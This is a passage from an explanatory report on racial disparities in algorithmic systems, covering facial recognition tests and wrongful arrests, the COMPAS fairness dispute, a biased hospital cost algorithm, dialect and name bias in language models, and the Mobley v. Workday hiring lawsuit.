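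Neither ratio measures the effect of race alone, because both compare extreme groups that also differ in sex and age, and NIST uses country of birth as an approximation of ethnicity. Police also probably run few searches for older women. The ratios show that a system with excellent average accuracy can perform very poorly for some people, but they don't reliably indicate how much more often police will get a false match for a young Black man than for a young white man.

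### The British test of police software

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, evaluates the software from the German company Cognitec that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery held about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own reference photograph in the gallery and 3,914 with it left out.

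The table shows the false positive rate at each threshold. The last row shows how often the software found people who were in the gallery.

| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
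| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| True positive rate, all volunteers | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The effect of race on false positives depends on sex. At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate is 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people, but nearly all the false positives for Black people come from searches for women. The rate for Black men is lower than the rate for Asian men or Asian women. At a threshold of 0.70, however, the rate for Black men is more than three times the rate for white men.

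The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. Black women have about 99 times the false positive rate of white women at 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and five times at 0.70. Lowering the threshold shrinks this ratio but gives far more Black women a false match. The ratio of 99 is imprecise because the rate for white women is so low that its standard error is as large as the rate itself. The gap between white people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance, but another sample might easily have produced a ratio of 40 or 300.

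Setting the threshold at 0.90 removes every false positive in the test but causes more misses. The miss rate also varies by race, with the software finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A miss leaves the police without a lead, which is a real drawback, but it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order a month later.

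If most of the lost leads had been correct, the laboratory results would suggest a much smaller fall. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true match rate by only about seven percentage points. One explanation is that many of the lost leads were false. Another is that real pictures of suspects are worse than the volunteers' photographs, so correct matches also scored too low. We can't tell from the 14% figure which explanation is right, and a police force that wants more leads has an incentive to assume the second.

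The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office claimed a match rate above 99% at the operational setting. That fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because the true positive rate at 0.85 was 97.4%. The data protection regulator, the ICO, wasn't told about the problem for more than a year. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

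### Why error rates differ between groups

The usual explanation is training data. A network trained on few images of Black women has little data for learning to tell them apart, so it may give two strangers similar templates. Verihubs reports that NIST attributes part of the gap to this, assuming that many developers train on mostly white databases. The 2019 study offers some support, since some algorithms from Asian developers, who probably had more Asian faces to train on, showed no large gap between Asian and white faces. But companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely confirm the explanation for a particular product.

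Image quality also matters, though perhaps less for false positives. NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and finds them even in pristine photographs. Blur, bad lighting and awkward angles mostly cause misses by lowering the score for the right person. Poor images can still contribute to a wrongful arrest indirectly. If the culprit's photograph scores badly, a lookalike may rank first, and police who keep getting empty candidate lists have a reason to lower the match threshold.

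Both the pictures police search with and the custody photographs they search against are often poor. In 2017, Paul Wiles, then the UK's biometrics commissioner, warned that the uneven quality of custody photographs risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations" (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had searched with composite pictures, a modern version of the artist's sketch. One of the academics who developed the composite system said that recognition rates with such pictures were very poor.

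The police can reduce or increase the effect of a biased algorithm by changing its match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses with live cameras, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, differences by race, age and sex were statistically insignificant, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black subjects than Asian or white subjects were falsely matched.

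The gallery also determines who can become a suspect. Only people whose photographs are in it can be wrongly returned as candidates, so a group that police arrest more often will have more members wrongly returned, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. Police in the UK also keep many photographs of people they never charged, although the High Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that the biometrics commissioner found millions of these photographs still available to search. Some American forces use Clearview AI, whose gallery consists of photographs copied from websites, so having no police record offers little protection.

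### The industry's reply

Vendors reply that the best products now have only small gaps between demographic groups, and that critics quote ratios because the underlying rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites the 2019 study, in which the false match rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men but still only one in a thousand. The association adds that NIST tests anything developers submit, including early versions unlikely to be sold.

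The French company Idemia announced in 2022 that a NIST verification test had found near-identical false match rates across groups for its software, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In August 2026, it announced that it had placed first in NIST's searches of police mugshots, which included a gallery of 12 million people, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). The Cognitec software in the British test, by contrast, dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since.

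The vendors are right that an average over all algorithms makes the best ones look worse than they are, and that old software is weak evidence about new software. But the argument that error rates are small in absolute terms works only for verification, as when a phone compares a face with a single stored template. One false match in a thousand may be tolerable there, but in a search of a million faces, the same rate would give about a thousand false matches. Police therefore need far stricter thresholds than those in the association's example, and a tenfold gap could persist even at the stricter thresholds.

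The Home Office has bought a replacement for the Cognitec software and says it can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. The old software also had settings with no significant variation in false positives. It produced none for any group at a setting of 0.90, and too few at 0.85 for the testers to detect a significant difference. The police tried a stricter setting but dropped it after a month. Whether the new software is fairer in use depends on whether it still finds enough suspects at its fair settings to satisfy the police forces that complained.

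Laboratory tests also leave out some features of real searches. The British volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, well framed and taken at close range, whereas a shop camera may film a thief from above and at a distance. The test gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the real one. If the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 followed the formula above, it would rise to about 19% in a gallery of 19 million. This is a rough extrapolation, since the real gallery has a different racial mix, but it shows that a low rate in a small gallery may not stay low in a large one. The test also left out the officers who review the candidates, whom the Home Office relies on to catch the software's mistakes.

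### From a match to an arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. His was the first wrongful arrest based on facial recognition to become widely known in the United States. A search using a blurry still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. The police had then put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft in person picked him out. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

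The line-up added little evidence beyond the face match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing his photograph with the same video was likely to see a resemblance too. Evidence of where he had been that day would have been a better check because it didn't depend on his face. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based solely on a face match or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

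In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they dismissed his alibi because of a facial recognition match. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. His arrest is one of more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. McConvey (2026) writes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that the common fault in the Jacksonville cases was treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

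A grandmother from Tennessee spent about six months in jail after a false match linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time. Investigators could have looked for this sort of evidence before they sought her arrest.

Courts have begun to treat an officer's failure to disclose a face match when seeking a warrant as a possible breach of the constitution. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His complaint alleges that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied on a face match alone, although the department's policy allows matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S.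 Chad Meredith let the case go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

The judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the suit, so Osorio still has to prove his account. But the judge's reasoning would apply to an arrest based on an uncorroborated match even if the software made few mistakes and was equally accurate for every racial group.

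### British arrests and the police inspectorate

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, where he had never been. He spent ten hours in a cell before anyone questioned him. When he asked the officers whether the man in the picture looked like him, Wilding reports, they laughed at how different the two men looked. His photograph was in the gallery because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out, and then released him without charge.

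Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to his arrest. The force still concluded that he hadn't been racially profiled, because officers had compared the pictures themselves before arresting him. If they did, they misidentified him too, and the mistake was bad enough that other officers found it funny.

South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over a stalking case. Facial recognition software had ranked him 32nd in its list of candidates. A racial gap in error rates might help explain why he was on the list, but it can't explain why the police arrested someone ranked so low.

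If there were many more cases, official records might not show them. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. Choudhury learned about the face search only because he complained. Two solicitors have told Wilding they are working on further claims, but people who never learn why the police came to them have little reason to call a solicitor.

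The police inspectorate for England and Wales, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, reported on these searches in November 2026 at the Home Office's request. According to CaraComp's summary, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces also failed to record some uses, and kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

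The 74% figure counts leads, whether or not they were correct. An earlier Scottish figure suggests that the correct share could be small. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of only 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2%. That sample included searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and poor record-keeping may have hidden some successes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, most leads may be wrong, even if officers expect otherwise.

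### Racial error gaps and police work

Biased software and careless policing multiply each other's effects, so the shares of wrongful arrests attributed to each need not add up to 100%.

If police ran 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom were in the gallery, about 99 of the searches for Black women would return a false candidate at the British test's rates for a threshold of 0.80, compared with one of the searches for white women. If officers wrongly arrested one false candidate in 20, they would arrest about five people through the first set of searches and probably nobody through the second. Almost none of those five arrests would have happened if the error rate for Black women had been as low as the rate for white women, and none would have happened if officers had properly checked the candidates, so both failures can be fully responsible for the same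 arrest.

The remedies have different effects, though. If officers check every match before acting, fewer innocent people of any race go to jail, but those who still do may be disproportionately Black or Asian. Equalising the error rates removes that source of disparity but doesn't protect a white suspect whose alibi nobody checks. It also helps no one if developers do it by making the software less accurate for white people.

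Getting people to check matches properly is also harder than official descriptions suggest. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both assess a match visually, and that investigators must seek corroboration before acting. Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that a *Washington Post* investigation found American officers routinely ignored similar rules and arrested the software's most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use of even accurate systems.

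The racial mix of the known cases is weak evidence about which cause matters more. The first few Americans known to have been arrested after a false match were all Black, which is consistent with the gaps in error rates NIST found. But several of them were arrested in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of the population is Black, so even unbiased software would have led to mostly Black people being wrongly arrested there. Later cases, such as those of Dillon and the Tennessee woman, show no evident racial pattern. The dozen or so known cases came to light mainly through lawyers and journalists, so they can't establish how often police wrongly arrest people from each group.

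The National Physical Laboratory adjusted its results to match the demographics of the people whom British police arrest. Black people account for about 10% of those arrests but 25% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while Asian people account for 8% of arrests and 31% of false candidates. White men account for 69% of arrests and only 29% of false candidates, but they are still the largest single group of false candidates, just ahead of Asian men. Even biased software would therefore probably produce many white victims, so a white victim doesn't show that the software is fair.

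These figures come from the balanced test gallery, which probably has a much higher share of Black and Asian people than the real one, so the true disparity may be smaller. The laboratory also found that whom the police search for can affect the racial mix of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. If the police search more often for suspects from one group, innocent people from that group will appear on more candidate lists, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image.

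Most current reforms concern police work. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In the UK, the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Such rules could have helped Williams, Osorio and Choudhury regardless of the software's error rates, but only if someone had enforced them. Florence already had a rule against treating a match as an identification when its police arrested Osorio.

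## How scoring and language systems treat racial groups differently

Race could affect the errors of facial recognition software because the software works on a person's appearance. Some systems used by courts, hospitals and employers also treat racial groups differently, even though they receive no photograph and no record of race. A risk score may reflect differences in how often the police arrest people from each group. A developer may train a system to predict a poor stand-in for what its users care about, such as medical spending instead of illness. Language models can learn associations between race and a person's name or dialect from their training text. Deleting race from the inputs doesn't prevent these problems, because many other inputs are correlated with race.

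### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its survey has more than 130 questions, none of them about race, and staff answer some of them from official records.

In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS risk scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters kept only the people scored before trial and looked up their later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

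| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

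ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. In the last row of the table, a higher-risk score meant roughly a 60% chance of a new arrest for either group, so the company argued that a judge had no reason to read the score differently for a Black defendant. Statisticians call this match between the groups predictive parity. Other researchers tested COMPAS for calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to mean the same for both groups, and it roughly passed.

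A score can fail Northpointe's kind of test, which checks whether people with the same score reoffend at similar rates across groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score (8 to 10) reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

In their dispute over racial bias, ProPublica and Northpointe used the same data and both had correct numbers, but they disagreed about whom to compare. ProPublica took the people who hadn't reoffended and counted how many had received a higher-risk score, while Northpointe took the people with higher-risk scores and counted how many had reoffended.

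### Why the two tests conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the conflict was more or less unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates four quantities that anyone can calculate for a group of defendants:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
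- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend. If the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.3, the score labels 70% of them, or 350, as high-risk. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone with that label, so the label covers 500 people, and 150 of them don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 30%.

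A second group of 1,000 has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 30%. The score correctly labels 210 of its 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 90 of its 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 13%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the score finds the same share of reoffenders in each, but a non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be labeled as one in the second.

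A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the score would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova also reports Kleinberg and colleagues' related finding that calibration conflicts with giving non-reoffenders the same average score across groups and doing the same for reoffenders.

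The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If Black defendants had reoffended at the white rate, with their PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 27.5% instead of 44.9%. Conversely, if white defendants had reoffended at the Black rate, their false positive rate would have been 38.3% instead of 23.5%. Unequal base rates therefore account for about 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points, and differences in PPV and FNR account for the rest.

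ProPublica's base rates were too high, however. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had correctly dropped non-reoffenders whom they couldn't follow for two years but had kept 998 reoffenders whom they should have dropped for the same reason. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who didn't reoffend. But the PPV, the share of people with a higher-risk score who were arrested again within two years, falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. This slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that a score means the same for both groups and makes the score much less impressive.

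This arithmetic doesn't settle which test matters. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy in which a high-risk score lengthens a defendant's sentence. If it added a year, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants who wouldn't have. That seems a serious wrong to people who did nothing to deserve the extra time. To remove this gap, though, a court would probably have to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, and so detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same scores. The dispute is over whether people with the same estimated risk should be treated the same, or whether people who wouldn't reoffend should face the same chance of a mistake whatever their race.

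Both tests also use new arrests to measure reoffending, since nobody has a record of the crimes people actually commit. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, COMPAS could predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overestimate how much crime Black defendants commit. To detect this, researchers would need a measure of crime that didn't depend on the police. Such measures are rare in criminal justice, but an American hospital had a comparable independent measure of illness.

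### A health programme that predicted spending

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

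At the hospital in the study, the algorithm automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them. The algorithm used insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but its developer had deliberately excluded race.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records, so they did not have to guess how it worked, as outsiders studying commercial software usually do. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients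 also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

This happened because the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them. Because patients who had trouble getting care cost less, the algorithm scored them as if they needed less care.

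If the hospital had held only cost data, the developer could have defended its scores as Northpointe did, by arguing that a given score meant the same future spending whatever the patient's race. But the medical records showed that patients of different races with the same score differed in health.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in two ways, which people sometimes confuse. In the first, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result is the better known of the two, but it relies on how ill patients turned out to be, which hospitals don't know when they calculate the scores.

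The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. When the algorithm predicted total costs, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This near doubling is a more realistic estimate of what a developer could achieve by changing the target. The change also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, as the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer the original target.

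Human review did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who entered the programme, and picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Police officers who review face matches have a similar problem, since they consider people the software has already selected.

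Researchers now call this sort of error label bias, because the label that an algorithm learns to predict differs from what its users want to know. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects the problem in the same health programme. Adding inputs doesn't necessarily help. For example, a patient's distance from a clinic may improve a prediction of spending because it captures how hard it is to get care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing between possible targets before anyone builds the full system. In a test on health insurance claims, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to find the least biased of three targets. The method can help only if the options include a better target, and the hospital's records happened to contain one.

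### Dialect and language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes, so it has no single target that a developer could replace. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether models had learned to associate African American English with unfavourable traits. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge recordings of one speaker using two dialects. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they gave the models short texts in African American English or standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and had them make predictions about the writer.

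In tests, GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more negative adjectives. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was a piece of the defendant's writing, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second hypothetical case, in which the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

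Courts don't decide cases on the basis of a tweet, so these percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a real trial. The more important finding was that the newer models gave mostly favourable adjectives when asked directly about Black people, but were still prejudiced against the dialect. Training on human feedback had improved the models' open statements about race without removing the association with dialect.

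All five models are now old, so the results don't show how a 2026 model behaves. But the results are still a reason to be cautious about tests that use only obvious racial cues, because developers have probably trained their models to handle those.

### Hiring tests since 2025

Most tests of hiring discrimination use names to signal race. In a 2004 American experiment, employers called back applicants with typically white names 50% more often than applicants with typically Black names and equivalent CVs. A more recent experiment at 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

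In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the same kind of experiment on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

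GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than human employers did in the recent experiment. Of the other 13 models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names, but their gaps were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after their initial training on text. This is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, so it's hard to say what was typical of that generation.

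The average gap can also understate how often a name changes the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of about 3 points in favour of Black names. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping any name for another can change a model's answer. But an applicant who loses an interview because of a name has a reasonable complaint whether or not race was the reason.

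Pooling men and women may also hide differences in how models treat Black men and Black women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a 2025 study by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised CVs. Models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, so a model with no overall gap might still discriminate against Black men if it favours Black women.

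Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested whether the wording of a job advertisement affects how language models rate candidates of different races. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair for the same job. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a polished professional style. Six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then rated how well the job suited candidates who were identical except for race.

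The second wording sharply lowered the ratings of non-white candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of ratings don't overlap, the effect was between 0.65 and 0.76. These prompts stated the candidate's race, and a further experiment identified that label as the main cause. An employer's system usually has no such label, so the effect in practice could be much smaller. The models were also far weaker than the best ones in 2026, though a company rating thousands of candidates might well choose a small model to save money.

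The direction of racial bias in these tests depends on the model, the wording and probably the applicant's sex, so they don't support the common claim that language models simply favour white applicants. None of the hiring tests used dialect, where Hofmann and colleagues found the bias that training had failed to remove. Having a person make the final decision may not help much. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), which Kitahara and Yamaguchi also describe, 528 participants screening CVs followed the recommendations of a racially biased model up to 90% of the time.

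### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American lawsuit over AI in hiring is against Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and received only rejections, some within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race even though the software never received it directly. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff. If so, the tools might learn to prefer people who resemble a mostly white workforce. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

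The federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, the American legal term for discrimination through a neutral-looking rule. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer, but the court accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent because they had plausibly handed it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The ruling matters beyond Workday because a single vendor's software may screen applicants for hundreds of employers.

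The case against Workday has advanced furthest on age, though people often cite it as an example of racial bias. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring class actions on other grounds, including race. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age group. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

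Workday's objections show how hard that will be to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the case concerns three features, built by two companies, that each customer can switch on and configure. Workday says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that didn't.

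That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. Applicants would see the same outcomes at both sets of employers even if the software had halved Black applicants' chances. A useful comparison would need the share of applicants from each racial group who got through, with and without the features. The tests of language models can't supply that data because they examined other products.

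### Race as a fixed attribute

All these studies sort people into racial groups and compare the results. Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that this treats race as a fixed attribute, like height. In their view, laws, institutions and everyday treatment produce race, and it has several dimensions that may not match. For example, the race a person reports on a form may differ from the one a police officer would assign.

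The studies above measure race in different ways. ProPublica used the sheriff's office's classifications. Obermeyer and colleagues used what patients had reported, and counted anyone who identified as Black and another race as Black. Gao and colleagues used names, and Hofmann and colleagues used a dialect that many Black Americans don't speak and some people of other races do. A lawyer who cites all four as evidence of "racial bias" is combining four different measurements. Each may suit its own purpose: an officer's perception is probably what matters in an arrest, while self-description may be a better guide to whether a patient trusts doctors.

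Hanna and colleagues also object that comparing error rates starts too late, after institutions have produced unequal data. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that the police arrest 80% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%. Chouldechova's equation would then show an unavoidable conflict between two kinds of fairness, even though the groups behaved identically and the police created the difference. Adjusting the score would not change the policing. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of reoffending.

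Defenders of metrics reply that unequal treatment would be much harder to prove without group comparisons. The hospital's algorithm excluded race and predicted costs accurately, so its ordinary operation would not have revealed a problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by dividing patients into the kind of crude categories that Hanna and colleagues criticise. They then used the same categories to measure the institutional cause, the $1,801 that the health system didn't spend. Metrics can therefore be used to measure institutional causes as well as an algorithm's error rates, provided that someone collects the data.

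American law also depends on such numbers. As a rule of thumb, regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is crude, since GPT-3.5's 2.12-point gap would violate it only if fewer than about 11% of white applicants got an interview. But a plaintiff who can't prove intent, as Mobley so far can't, has little to rely on besides comparisons between groups, and these require records of each applicant's group. Workday points out in its filing that the plaintiffs' own expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company doesn't include it.

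## How the handling of personal data becomes a privacy failure

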